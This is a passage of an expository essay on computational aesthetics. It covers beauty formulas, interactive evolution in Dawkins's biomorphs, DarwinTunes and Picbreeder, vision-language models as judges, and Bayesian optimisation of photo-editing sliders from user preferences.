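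That is good evidence that Eysenck's formula describes the shapes people saw, but an optimiser would quickly move on to other shapes. A regular polygon with 100 sides gets 1 for mirror symmetry, 1 for balance and 3 for rotation, so even with the full penalty of 2 its order is 3. Multiplying that by a complexity of 100 gives 300, more than twelve times the square's score. Adding sides raises the score without limit, although the shape already looks like a circle. Eysenck used his own measures of order and complexity, so these figures only illustrate the effect of multiplying the two. He also expected the final formula to be more complicated.

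The psychologist Daniel Berlyne later predicted that people like medium complexity best, which would rule out both the plain square and the endless polygon. Van Geert and Wagemans cite many experiments that agree, but others found that liking rises steadily with complexity, and a few found that people like medium complexity least. The results differ partly because studies measure complexity in different ways and partly because people have different tastes. In research on fractal patterns, one group preferred medium complexity, another preferred more complex patterns, and a third preferred simpler ones. A formula fitted to the average of such groups may suit none of them.

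Training in art may affect preferences too, though reports differ on how. Studio International (1972) describes an experiment in which artists preferred simple polygons and non-artists complex ones. Douchová writes that artists tend to prefer less regular, less predictable objects. Both could be true, since a shape can have few sides and still be irregular.

### Formulas as fitness functions

Counting a polygon's symmetries by hand is slow, and paintings have no clear equivalent of sides to count. In 1958, the French theorist Abraham Moles proposed using Claude Shannon's information theory to redefine order as predictability and complexity as unpredictability. A program can estimate an image's unpredictability by measuring how much the image compresses. A plain grey square shrinks to almost nothing, while television static hardly shrinks.

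Penousal Machado and Amílcar Cardoso used compression in a formula of 1998, which in simplified form is

value = complexity of the image / difficulty of processing it

They estimated complexity with JPEG compression and processing difficulty with fractal compression, which describes parts of an image as shrunken copies of other parts. An optimiser that maximised complexity alone would evolve static. Dividing by processing difficulty lowers the score of static, which contains no useful copies of itself, so intricate images that repeat themselves at different sizes score highest.

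In 2010 Eelco den Heijer and Gusz Eiben gave an evolutionary program four formulas, including this one, and let it breed images without human choices. Each formula produced images in its own recognisable style. They also scored the images bred under one formula with the others, and found that only a narrow range of images scored highly under some formulas. If all four had measured beauty, images that scored highly under one should also have scored highly under the others. Johnson and colleagues object that such papers rarely explain, before using a formula, how it relates to human judgement. Machado and Cardoso had also designed their formula for monochrome images, but the experiment applied it to colour images.

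Formulas for the beauty of screen layouts have had the same trouble. *A Mathematical Theory of Interface Aesthetics* gives formulas for qualities such as symmetry and equilibrium. The one for equilibrium is based on the distance between the centre of mass of everything displayed and the centre of the screen. Mõttus and Lamas (2013), in *The Evaluation of Interface Aesthetics*, applied 13 such measures to the websites of eight art museums and had 41 people rate the same sites. The site that ranked first on the average of the measures also ranked first with the participants, but the site that ranked second on the average ranked last with them. The rank correlation between the two lists is only about 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

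Eight websites is a small sample, and none of the 13 measures accounts for colour. A person must also divide each page into rectangles, and different people may divide it differently. An improved formula might therefore do better, but this one did not give designers useful guidance.

### An order instead of a number

Krol and McCormack (2026), in *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model*, compared old and new ways of scoring abstract images. They used drawings from an artist's program that has 17 adjustable settings and draws looping lines. The artist had sold embroideries of the program's output in galleries. The artist made 1,500 pairwise comparisons among 100 drawings, and a rating system similar to Elo turned these choices into a ranking. Krol and McCormack then ranked the same drawings with four complexity formulas and two kinds of AI model.

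One model, CLIP-IQA, scores each drawing by whether it matches the words "good design" better than "bad design". The other is a model judge that looks at two drawings, describes them and picks the more artistic one. To support the pairwise method, Krol and McCormack cite an argument from psychology that feelings are ordinal, meaning that people can tell which of two things they like better but have no inner scale for scoring them. On this view, the square's 1.5 and the star's 1.0 might rank them by beauty, but it would be meaningless to call the square one and a half times as beautiful.

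| Method | Rank correlation with the artist | Drawings shared with the artist's top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fractal dimension | 0.06 | about 1 |
| Best complexity formula | 0.43 | about 2 |
| CLIP-IQA, one score per drawing | 0.79 | about 9 |
| Model judge, pairwise | 0.80 | about 9 |
| Random order | 0 | 4 on average |

The ordinal argument gets little support here, because scoring the drawings one by one worked about as well as comparing them in pairs. Comparing all 4,950 pairs took 16 minutes, while scoring the drawings with CLIP-IQA took less than a second. The program that bred new drawings picked parents by rank, so it needed only the order of the drawings. Birkhoff's general formula, M = f(O/C), also allows for using only the order, because he left f unspecified and any f that rises with O/C gives the same ranking of polygons.

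The formulas' poor results need careful interpretation because rank correlation detects only steady rises and falls. If the artist likes a medium fractal dimension best, the correlation will be near zero even though fractal dimension matters. But the best complexity formula found fewer of the artist's top 20 than a random draw would, which suggests that the most complex drawings were not the ones the artist admired.

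The top of the list matters most for an optimiser, and the AI models also did badly there. Each model's top ten shared about one drawing with the artist's top ten, as expected by chance. The set included many messy, randomly generated drawings, so much of the high correlation probably comes from telling those apart from the orderly ones. When the artist used the model judge to breed new drawings, it found some promising designs, but after several generations the drawings tended to become too dark and dense. Asking it to avoid dense drawings did not fully fix this.

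### Sibley's argument

The philosopher Frank Sibley gave a reason to expect such failures in "Aesthetic Concepts" (1959). Anyone with normal eyesight can see that a vase is pale, thin or curved. To see that it is delicate, graceful or garish takes taste, by which Sibley meant an ability to notice such qualities. He argued that no description in words of the ordinary kind is sufficient to establish that a word of the aesthetic kind applies:

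1. Aesthetic qualities depend on ordinary features. A vase is delicate because of its colour and its curves, and a slight change to a curve can spoil it.
2. For a word like "square", a list of features settles the question. For "intelligent" there is no fixed list, but some abilities always count in favour, and enough of them settle it.
3. "Delicate" works in neither way. Pale colours and thin curves may make one vase delicate and another insipid.
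4. Someone can therefore accept every item on a list of ordinary features and still have good reason to deny that the vase is delicate.

Birkhoff's formula is easy to criticise because it adds a point for mirror symmetry wherever it occurs. In most experiments people prefer symmetry, but Van Geert and Wagemans mention research in which people preferred Mondrian's paintings to symmetrical versions. A more elaborate formula could make the value of symmetry depend on the rest of the picture, but Sibley would expect other pictures to require further exceptions.

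The architect Christopher Alexander (1960), in *A Result in Visual Aesthetics*, came to a similar view by experiment. He describes a 12-year-old girl who, when asked which two of three pictures were most alike, immediately paired two similar views of Venice. Then she remembered that she had to give a reason, and switched to a different pair because both had boats in them. Her switch shows that asking for criteria can change the judgement they are supposed to explain. In his own experiment, Alexander asked six people to sort eight abstract forms without using words. They largely agreed on which forms were alike but disagreed about which they preferred. He suggested that visible qualities cannot explain a form's beauty, though with so few participants this was only a hypothesis.

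Sibley's argument has limits. If a vase is delicate because of its ordinary features, an exact copy should look just as delicate to the same viewer. A complete description of the vase might therefore determine whether it is delicate, even if no checklist does. Sibley also allowed that features can rule a quality out. For example, a painting made only of a few pale bars on a pale ground cannot be garish. A written formula may therefore be more useful for rejecting hopeless candidates before a person looks at the rest.

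Defenders of formulas can also reply that they never meant to define beauty. A formula might still predict which shapes people will like. Johnson and colleagues adopt a definition of computational aesthetics along these lines, as research on methods that make aesthetic decisions much as people do. Sibley's argument allows for such predictions, because features that don't guarantee delicacy can still make it likely.

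But the reply gives up Birkhoff's hope of measuring beauty without reference to an observer, because it treats the formula as wrong whenever viewers disagree with it. The formula's success with one set of objects also doesn't carry over to another. Krol and McCormack cite earlier work in which the best complexity measure varied between collections of evolved art, so a proxy might be valid only for a particular artist or medium. An optimiser makes this worse by producing objects that nobody has judged, such as the polygon with 100 sides. To check whether the formula still works for these objects, someone has to show them to people, who could also choose among them directly.

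## Breeding tunes and pictures by human choice

In interactive evolution, a person replaces the fitness function. A program makes variations on a picture or a tune, the person picks the ones worth keeping, and the program makes variations on those. The person never has to explain a choice, so Sibley's doubts about written criteria don't apply. But people are slow and get bored, which limits how far the search can go.

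### Biomorphs and tired users

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the method in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) to illustrate how far small changes can lead when something selects among them. Dawkins wrote a program that draws branching stick figures, called biomorphs, from nine numbers that act as genes. Some genes set the length and direction of the branches, and one sets how many times they fork. Breeding a biomorph takes four steps:

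1. The program draws a parent and a set of its offspring. Each offspring differs from the parent by one step, up or down, in one gene, so nine genes allow 18 different offspring.
2. The person picks one offspring, for any reason or none.
3. The chosen offspring becomes the new parent, and the rest disappear.
4. The person repeats this until satisfied or fed up.

Dawkins expected trees and was astonished to get insects. At first the program saved only pictures of the insects, not their genes, so he had to search for them again.

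Every generation requires a human decision, which limits how many generations are practical. AlphaGo Zero learned from about five million games, but someone who picks a biomorph every ten seconds gets through only 360 generations in an hour, and few people would want to continue for longer than that. Tunes take even longer to judge because the listener has to hear them one at a time. Playing 20 eight-second tunes takes 2 minutes and 40 seconds, so 2,500 generations would take one listener 111 hours.

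Researchers call this problem user fatigue. Most early tools had a single user, and fatigue kept the runs short, according to *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026). One remedy is to choose the questions well enough that far fewer judgements are needed. Another is to share the work among many people, as a music website and a picture website did.

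### DarwinTunes

The music website was a side project of Robert MacCallum, who normally worked on the genetics of mosquitoes. MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of Music by Public Choice*, wanted to know how much of music's development listeners could produce by themselves, with no composer. Their program, DarwinTunes, started from random sounds. Before the public arrived, it ran 100 generations without any human choice to build up variety, as New Atlas reports. From then on, it worked as follows, according to a news release, Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012):

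1. The program keeps a population of 100 loops, each eight seconds long.
2. Visitors to the website rate loops on a five-point scale, from "I can't stand it!" to "I love it!" They can't see each other's ratings.
3. As soon as 20 loops have ratings, the program takes the top ten and pairs them up.
4. Each of the five pairs has four offspring, which mix musical elements of both parents and add a few random mutations.
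5. The 20 offspring replace the whole batch, including their parents. This completes one generation.

Inside Science's *Evolution Produces Tasteful Tunes* (2012) reports that 6,931 listeners gave 85,533 ratings to 50,480 loops over 2,513 generations. Sharing the work dealt with fatigue, since the average listener rated only about 12 loops. But the average loop got fewer than two ratings, so many loops must have become parents because one listener happened to like them. Some of these accidents cancel out over time, because many different listeners hear each family of similar loops.

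The designers also ruled out most possible sounds before any listener voted. MacCallum told Inside Science that they fixed each loop at four bars of four beats and used the usual Western 12-note scale so that the loops wouldn't sound alien. They avoided the sound of real instruments because some people hate particular ones, such as accordions.

Ratings collected during the breeding can't show whether the music improved, because listeners may get harder to please as the loops get better. The team ran a separate test in which people rated loops from different generations without knowing which generation each came from. These raters preferred the more evolved loops. Average appeal rose quickly for about 600 generations and then stayed flat, according to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*.

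### Why the music stopped improving

The loops might have stopped improving because they were already as good as eight-second loops can be, or because listeners no longer agreed on which were better. It is also possible that listeners kept choosing well but the offspring didn't inherit what made their parents good. To find out, MacCallum and colleagues used an equation that the population geneticist George Price published in 1970. It splits the change in any average trait from one generation to the next into two parts, and *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* writes it, in slightly different symbols, as

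Δz̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z) + E(wδ)/w̄

Here z is a parent's value for the trait, w is its number of offspring, w̄ is the average number of offspring, and δ is the difference between the offspring's trait value and the parent's. The first term, a covariance, is the effect of selection. It is positive if loops with a high z have more offspring than others. The second term, an average over the population, is the effect of transmission. It is negative if offspring tend to have a lower z than their parents.

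Suppose that four loops have an appeal of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which averages 2.5. Listeners choose the best two, which have four offspring between them, so each parent counts as having two. The covariance is the average of w times z, minus the product of their averages:

(0×1 + 0×2 + 2×3 + 2×4)/4 − 1×2.5 = 3.5 − 2.5 = 1.0

Selection therefore raises the average appeal by 1.0 if the offspring are as good as their parents. The table shows what happens if they are worse, or if listeners choose at random.

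| | Parents' average | Offspring's average | Selection | Transmission | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good inheritance | 3.5 | 3.3 | +1.0 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Poor inheritance | 3.5 | 2.5 | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Random choices | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Poor inheritance and random choices both leave the average flat, but the equation separates their effects. In DarwinTunes, the problem was mostly inheritance. MacCallum and colleagues found that offspring had come to resemble their parents less closely, so each generation lost about as much as the listeners' choices gained.

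The team used music-analysis software to measure how clear the chords were and how complex the rhythm was. Loops with clearer chords or more complex rhythms tended to get higher ratings. From these two traits, the team estimated which combination listeners would like best. The loops had stopped short of that combination, which is further evidence that the listeners' taste still left room for improvement.

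The software also helps to distinguish luck from poor inheritance. Each loop got so few ratings that many became parents through luck, and the offspring of a lucky loop will get lower ratings even if inheritance is perfect. Putting the ratings themselves into the equation would therefore count some of this luck as poor inheritance. Luck with the voters doesn't change a loop's chords, however, and Scientific American reports that chord clarity and rhythmic complexity levelled off at around the same time as appeal.

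Inheritance gets worse as the music gets better because random changes do more harm to good music than to noise. Changing a note in random noise makes it neither better nor worse on average, whereas changing a note in a good chord usually spoils the chord. Mixing two parents can do similar damage. If a bass line and a melody suit each other, an offspring that gets only one of them may sound worse than either parent. The biologist Chris Adami favoured mixing as the explanation in a published commentary. As the BEACON Center summarises it, clear chords and complex rhythms tended to occur together in the appealing loops, and mating probably broke up the combination.

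The Price equation can't show which of these explanations is right, because it only measures how much selection and transmission each contributed to the change. The team planned to try different rates of mutation and mixing. Another possible fix is to let the best loops survive alongside their offspring, so that a good loop could not disappear after one round of mating. But with fewer than two ratings per loop, the program would often keep the wrong ones.

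### How much do listeners explain?

Unlike human musicians, DarwinTunes makes its changes blindly. *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution* (Claidière, Kirby and Sperber, 2012), a letter to the journal that had published the experiment, argues that the assumption of blind change explains much of the result. If changes are rare and random, selection has to account for nearly all of the outcome. But people who pass on a song alter it towards what they find easy to remember or natural to sing.

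Their main evidence comes from experiments in which Simon Kirby, one of the three, had people learn an artificial language and pass it on to the next learner. Nobody selected the better versions, but the languages acquired fundamental properties of real ones simply because of the way people learn. They call this strikingly similar to what happened in DarwinTunes, although they accept that selection matters too.

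Later work on music supports them. Anglada-Tort, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale iterated singing experiments reveal oral transmission mechanisms underlying music evolution*, passed melodies from singer to singer online and found that the singers' biases were enough to produce musical structures. These biases came from the voice, culture and the way people think. The review *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* mentions a similar result for drumming, where repeated copying quickly leads to the kinds of rhythm found around the world. It concludes that both the makers of music and its audience must be taken into account.

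MacCallum and colleagues claimed less than the letter might suggest. They acknowledge that composers and musicians are responsible for much of music's development, and that social groups influence what people like. Their experiment shows that selection by listeners can turn noise into something musical, but it can't show how much real music came about that way.

The letter implies that if the part of an optimiser that generates candidates already encodes some knowledge of music, people can use their few judgements to choose between decent tunes. Earle and colleagues mention programs in which a language model mutates text or code. Such a program biases the search towards certain kinds of result, which may not be the kinds the user prefers.

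Sharon Levy, who taught music literature at the Juilliard School, raised a different objection in Inside Science. Much of what people admire in Western music is how a piece develops its material over a long time, and an eight-second loop is too short for that. MacCallum agreed that "more pleasing is not the same as a Mahler symphony." Longer pieces would also make listener fatigue much worse, since rating one symphony takes as long as rating several hundred loops.

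### Picbreeder

The picture website, Picbreeder, opened in 2008 and closed around 2016. Its users bred abstract patterns into butterflies, skulls and cars, and no one user had to do all the breeding. A small neural network generates each picture. It takes a point's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the point's colour. The program repeats this for every point to produce the whole picture.

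*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) explains why the results look orderly. Most networks use the same simple function in every neuron, but a neuron in these networks may use a wave or a bell curve. If brightness is a bell curve in x, the picture shows a bright vertical band that fades equally to the left and right. If brightness is a sine wave in y, the picture has horizontal stripes. A neuron that adds the two gives stripes that are brightest in the middle, and the left half still mirrors the right.

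Breeding starts with very small networks. A mutation can change the strength of a connection or add a new connection or neuron. A new neuron that takes its input from a symmetrical pattern can easily produce another symmetrical pattern, so a face may change its expression without losing its symmetry. A random mutation therefore often changes the whole picture, whereas random changes to individual pixels would only add specks.

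A user could start from random networks or branch from a picture another user had published. The user then picked favourites in each generation and published the result for others to branch from. Half of all sessions lasted no more than 11 generations. The average was 22 because a few sessions ran much longer, one of them for 765 generations. At the average length, a picture with ten published ancestors would have more than 200 generations behind it, even if no single session had lasted more than 30.

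The family trees contain some large jumps. Earle and colleagues trace one car back through a frog and an eye to a face. The person who published the eye was presumably not trying to make a car, but someone later saw something else in the picture and took it in a new direction.

Picbreeder avoided two weaknesses of DarwinTunes. First, published pictures stayed in the archive, so a bad mutation could spoil an offspring but never its parent. Second, its users didn't have to agree. DarwinTunes used everyone's ratings to breed a single population, so a loop that a tenth of the listeners loved could easily die out. On Picbreeder, a single user who liked a picture could give it descendants.

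### Breeding the same picture twice

Picbreeder's pictures and their networks survive, so researchers could take one picture as a target and use an evolutionary program to breed it again. The program would score each candidate by its likeness to the target, so no person would have to choose. Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley, one of Picbreeder's creators, reported in 2011 that this fails.

The likely reason is that a candidate's resemblance to the target is a poor measure of how close it is to producing the target through further breeding. If the target is a pale skull on a dark background, a plain pale blob matches most of it. A candidate with two symmetrical dark patches in the wrong places may need far fewer generations to become a skull, but it matches fewer points, so the program discards it. Similarly, a program selecting for resemblance to the car would not have favoured the frog.

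Some optimisers with a target can still reach the pictures. Earle and colleagues cite work in which evolution did better when it also kept a variety of candidates. They also report that gradient descent works well on a network with a fixed layout. It adjusts all the connections together, so it is less likely to get stuck than a search that makes random changes to a few.

Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same skull, one bred on Picbreeder and one trained by gradient descent to copy the picture. Each neuron in these networks produces a value for every point in the image, so its output can be shown as a picture. These pictures build up the skull in an orderly way in the bred network, but in the trained one, information about a single feature is scattered over several places and mixed with information about other features. Kumar and colleagues call this scattered and mixed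 arrangement a "fractured entangled representation" and compare it to messy code full of copied passages.

Changing one connection at a time reveals the difference. In the bred network, one connection opens and closes the skull's mouth, and another makes an eye wink. Changes to the trained network tend to distort the picture more chaotically. Both networks score perfectly if only the finished picture is judged, but an artist who wants to vary the skull would much prefer the bred one.

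Kumar and colleagues suspect that large AI models have the same hidden disorder and that it harms their creativity and ability to learn. The skull is weak evidence for this, since each network draws just one picture, and they describe their paper as a way to start a discussion. The cause of the disorder is also unclear. They expect evolution to produce it too when aimed at a single fixed goal, which would make the goal the cause. But the two skull networks differ in more than whether they had a target. The bred network started small and gained neurons one by one, while the trained one had its full layout from the start.

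### Vision-language models as the users

A model judge doesn't get tired, so it might remove the limit on interactive evolution. Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its users with vision-language models, mostly Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each session went as follows:

1. The model sees 100 pictures from the archive. They consist of the top-rated, the best recent ones, the most often branched, the newest and a random selection, with 20 of each. It branches from one picture or starts afresh.
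2. It sees 15 pictures and picks one or more as parents. It can also change the strength of the mutations and switch between colour and grey.
3. After 20 generations, it publishes one picture with a title.
4. After every five publications, a new copy of the model, with no memory of the earlier sessions, rates a sample of the archive from 1 to 5.

Each run had 2,000 sessions, and the experimenters ran each setting six times. They had first let the models decide when to publish, but the models published very quickly and often submitted tiny variations of the same picture.

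The experimenters compared archives on four measures. For recognisable objects, they had a separate model find the picture that best matched each of 1,824 nouns for things. For visual variety, they picked 100 pictures that were as different as possible and measured how far from these they had to reach to cover the whole archive. They did the same with one-sentence captions to measure variety of content. The last measure, tree balance, is low when users keep branching from the same few favourites.

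| Who chose | Recognisable objects | Visual variety | Variety of content | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (all choices random) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Model, standard settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model, a quarter of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Model, no memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Model, memory of ten steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
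| Model, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

With standard settings, the model produced nearly as many recognisable objects as people did, but its archive was hardly more varied than a random one and contained dozens of near-identical foxes and fishbones. Replacing a quarter of the model's selections with random ones increased variety without reducing the number of recognisable objects, though the pictures became less sharp. Replacing more than a quarter made the objects harder to recognise. Even with the added randomness, the model kept choosing the same pictures to branch from.

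Memory had a less predictable effect. A model that saw only the current 15 pictures often published duplicates. Also showing it the previous step, which was the standard setting, largely fixed this. With ten steps of memory, the results got worse again, and several runs filled up with near-photographic soda cans seen from above. Memory of the whole session brought back some variety, but the experimenters had also added an instruction to publish something new, so the improvement may not come from memory.

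To imitate a crowd, the experimenters gave the same model different personalities, each described in a sentence such as "You act like a plumber searching for leaks in the visual pipes." With ten personalities, each tended to stay in its own part of the archive. One looking for the red of terracotta published a long series of plain reddish squares. With 1,000 personalities, a model seldom found its own kind of picture among the 100 on offer and had to work with what others had made, and variety rose to about the human level.

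On three of the four measures, the archive with 1,000 personalities roughly equals or beats the human one. But 10–20% of it consists of busy grey patterns that show nothing in particular. Earle and colleagues suspect that these work like optical illusions, in which the model finds whatever fits its personality. A caption-writing model describes each one differently, which gives the archive a high score for variety of content. This looks like over-optimisation of a proxy, even though nobody trained the models on these measures.

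Earle and colleagues find the human archive more varied and more evocative. People took larger steps from one publication to the next and ended up with cleaner pictures. The researchers base this on their own impression and suggest asking independent people to judge. The comparison also isn't quite even, because they instructed the models to breed pictures that "resemble familiar real-world objects", whereas people on the original site bred whatever they liked. People could also see the titles and tags of published pictures, which may have given them ideas.

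Gemini 3 Pro, though newer, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept returning to mushrooms. Using a model also doesn't remove the cost of judgement. If the model keeps the whole session in memory, building an archive of about 10,000 pictures, as large as the human one, costs around $10,000 in model fees.

One breeding run produced a network that drew a skull, and small changes to the network's connections mostly left the image looking like a skull. None of the connections controlled a single feature as neatly as those in the human-bred network, but the changes did less damage than they had in the network trained by gradient descent.

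### Can a search do without an objective?

Stanley and his colleague Joel Lehman drew a general lesson from Picbreeder in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). They argue that the steps towards an ambitious goal seldom resemble the goal. For example, early computers depended on vacuum tubes, but nobody invented them to build a computer. A search that keeps only what resembles the goal discards such steps. Stanley and Lehman therefore advise people with ambitious goals to stop measuring progress towards them and instead collect whatever seems interesting. They accept that planning works for modest goals, where the steps are already known.

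Picbreeder's users did have criteria for their choices, although the car that came from a frog and the failure to breed known pictures again both fit this argument well. Earle and colleagues mention one prolific user, "BurnedDirt", who stuck to clean shapes and straight lines, while others went for insects or faces. Whoever bred the car from the frog probably noticed a hint of a car at some point and then selected for it. Choosing without any criterion produces the random archive, which has few recognisable objects.

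Stanley and Lehman can accept all this because they reject only a fixed, distant goal for the whole search. A user's preference for the picture on the screen is a criterion for the next step, and another user can abandon it. So the disagreement is about whether adding a distant goal is harmful.

The failure to breed the same pictures again is weaker evidence that fixed targets do harm than it first appears. The evolutionary program had to reach one particular skull. Picbreeder's users reached that skull too, but nobody had asked them to, and they would have counted thousands of other pictures as successes. A fairer test would ask a group of users to breed a picture from somewhere else, and they might fail too. Gradient descent did reach the skull with a fixed target, so the harm depends on the optimiser and on how one measures progress. The disorder inside the trained network may be a real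 drawback, but only for someone who wants to develop the picture further.

DarwinTunes also shows that doing without a distant goal isn't enough. Its listeners had no particular tune in mind and simply rated what they heard, yet the music stopped improving after 600 generations. Picbreeder kept every published picture and let people follow their different tastes, which may explain its success better than the lack of an objective does. Work on evolution with a target supports this explanation, since it had better results when the program kept a variety of candidates.

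The argument against objectives is most convincing for a community that would be happy with any of a large number of discoveries and can tolerate many dead ends. It is less useful to a single user who wants something specific. Someone who needs a picture of a skull for a poster by Friday can search the archive for one, but can't rely on other users happening to breed one in time.

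## Adjusting a photograph with sliders: finding one person's preference in few questions

Someone improving a holiday photograph in an editing program can adjust sliders for brightness, contrast, saturation and colour balance, and the best combination is the one they like most. They can't try every combination, because ten sliders with ten positions each give ten billion, according to *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2025). Moving one slider at a time doesn't work well either, because a brighter picture may need more contrast, which may then make the colours too strong.

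Breeding the picture would take many choices, and users get tired. *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (Koyama, Sato and Goto, 2020) therefore has the computer do a lot of calculation between questions so that the user has to answer only a few.

### A running guess about the user's taste

As in the poster example, g(x) is how much the user likes the picture at slider settings x. Bayesian optimisation is a standard method for functions like this, which take a lot of time or effort to measure. Engineers use it, for example, to find good training settings for a neural network, where each measurement requires training the network again. The method estimates the whole function, updates that estimate after each measurement, and uses it to choose the next one.

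In 2007, Eric Brochu, Nando de Freitas and Abhijeet Ghosh replaced the measurements with comparisons between two pictures. Researchers call this preferential Bayesian optimisation. Each round has four steps:

1. A Gaussian process describes the current guess about g. For every possible setting, it gives a most likely value μ and an uncertainty σ, on the assumption that similar settings have similar values.
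2. The program looks for the setting with the highest expected improvement and shows it next to the best picture so far.
3. The user picks one of the two.
4. A choice model, such as the Bradley–Terry model, converts the pick into evidence about the gap between the two values. The program then updates μ and σ for all settings, including those the user has never seen.

The expected improvement of a setting x is

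EI(x) = E[max(g(x) − g⁺, 0)]

where g⁺ is the value of the best setting so far, and E is the average over all the values that g(x) might turn out to have. A disappointing picture counts as 0, not as a loss, because the user can simply keep the old one. For a bell-shaped uncertainty, the average works out as

EI(x) = (μ − g⁺)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (μ − g⁺)/σ

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the area under that curve to the left of z. A setting can have a high expected improvement either because its likely value is high or because its value is very uncertain.

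### Two rounds with two sliders

Suppose the user has only brightness and contrast to set, each from 0 to 100. Before the first question, every setting has μ = 0 and σ = 1. If two settings lie d points apart, the correlation between their values is exp(−d²/800). Settings 10 points apart then have a correlation of 0.88, and settings 40 points apart have one of only 0.14. (All these figures are invented.)

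**Round 1.** The program has no answers yet, so it picks two settings at random. One is dark (brightness 30) and the other is bright (brightness 70), both with contrast 50. The user picks the bright one. The values that best fit both this answer and the starting guess are 0.30 for the bright version and −0.30 for the dark one. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.60 means that the user would pick the bright version about 65% of the time. The estimate is cautious because a single answer could be a mistake.

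**Round 2.** The program calculates the expected improvement of many other settings. The table shows four of them, calculated as if the two estimates from the first round were exact, to keep the sums short.

| Brightness, contrast | Likely value μ | Uncertainty σ | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 60 (close to the dark version) | −0.27 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| 70, 60 (close to the bright version) | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
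| 70, 80 (further from the bright version) | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| 0, 100 (far from both) | −0.01 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

The setting 70, 60 has the highest likely value, but it looks so much like the bright version that the user would gain little from seeing it. The program instead tries 70, 80. The value of this setting is less certain, but it is close enough to the winner to share some of its appeal. The program shows it next to the bright version, and the user picks the new one.

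The estimates are now −0.38 for the dark version, 0.06 for the bright one and 0.39 for the one with more contrast. The bright version's estimate has fallen because it has now lost a comparison as well as won one. The user has never seen the setting 90, 90, but its estimate has risen from 0.03 to 0.22 because it resembles the new winner. Real systems also use the answers to estimate how quickly the user's liking changes as each slider moves.

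### One slider instead of two pictures

A choice between two pictures gives the program little information. Koyama, Sato and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Line Search for Efficient Visual Design Optimization by Crowds*, replaced it with a single slider. One end of the slider is the best setting so far, and the other is the setting with the highest expected improvement. The position t, between 0 and 1, gives the mixture

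x(t) = (1 − t) · x(best) + t · x(candidate)

In round 2 above, the user could have dragged the contrast from 50 towards 80 and stopped at 68, a value neither picture had. In a larger task, a single slider changes several settings at once, and the user only has to watch the picture.

The program records that the chosen point beat both ends of the slider. For this it needs a choice model that can handle more than two options. Under the usual one, the probability of choosing option c is

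P(c) = exp(g(c)) / Σ exp(g(j))

where the sum runs over all the options. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again.

Koyama and colleagues found that the slider led to better settings in fewer rounds than pairwise comparison, both in simulations and with paid online workers. Each photograph had six adjustable settings, but workers saw only one slider, which changed several of them at once. Koyama and Igarashi report that in each of 15 rounds, the program sent the same slider to seven workers, waited for at least five answers and took the median position. Each answer cost 5 cents, so a finished photograph cost $5.25, and the examples took about 68 minutes each on average.

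Other workers then saw the result beside the original photograph and the automatic corrections from Adobe Photoshop and Lightroom. More of them chose the crowd's version than any other. The crowd's version had an advantage, though, because the same kind of people had produced and judged it. A photographer with unusual taste might well have preferred another version, and taking the median would have hidden that taste during the search.

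### A grid of pictures

The 2020 system, Sequential Gallery, lets the user search a plane instead of a line. The screen shows a grid of 25 versions of the photograph, with the best so far in the centre. The program puts the setting with the highest expected improvement at one corner of the plane, and chooses the direction of the other diagonal to maximise the average expected improvement across the plane.

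The user clicks the best version, and the grid zooms in on the area around it, covering half the previous width. After four clicks the round ends, and the program records that the user preferred the final choice to the centre of the plane and its four corners. It then builds a new plane around that choice.

Koyama and colleagues first tested the search without people, using mathematical functions of 5 to 20 variables in place of a user's taste. They ran each method 50 times. Searching planes came closer to the best setting than searching lines at every stage. Choosing the plane by expected improvement also beat choosing it at random, but only after the first few rounds, or after ten in the hardest case. They suggest that the early answers cover so little of the space that the first choices are almost pure exploration. A person who stops after five rounds may therefore benefit more from the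 grid than from how the planes are chosen.

They then asked five students and a researcher to improve two photographs each for Facebook or Instagram by adjusting 12 settings. Participants went through 15 rounds per photograph and pressed a button when they were satisfied. They did so in 11 of the 12 tasks, after 5.4 rounds on average. In the remaining task, the participant already liked the original. A round took about 15 seconds, so most people had a picture they liked in under a minute and a half.

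This result is promising, but only six people took part, and nobody did the same task with ordinary sliders for comparison. Li and colleagues later tested a very similar gallery on 12 people, who each adjusted 16 landscapes. They were satisfied within 15 rounds in only 77% of the tasks, and the successful tasks took 9.5 rounds. Their task may have been harder, since they had to give each picture a particular look, such as "warm" or "blue hour", rather than just make it appealing.

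The grid works only for things people can judge at a glance. Comparing 25 synthesiser sounds would mean listening to them one after another. Bayesian optimisation also tends to perform poorly with more than about 20 variables, and an animated face often has around 50. Koyama and colleagues advise users to choose a moderate number of relevant sliders before they begin.

### Starting from what earlier users liked

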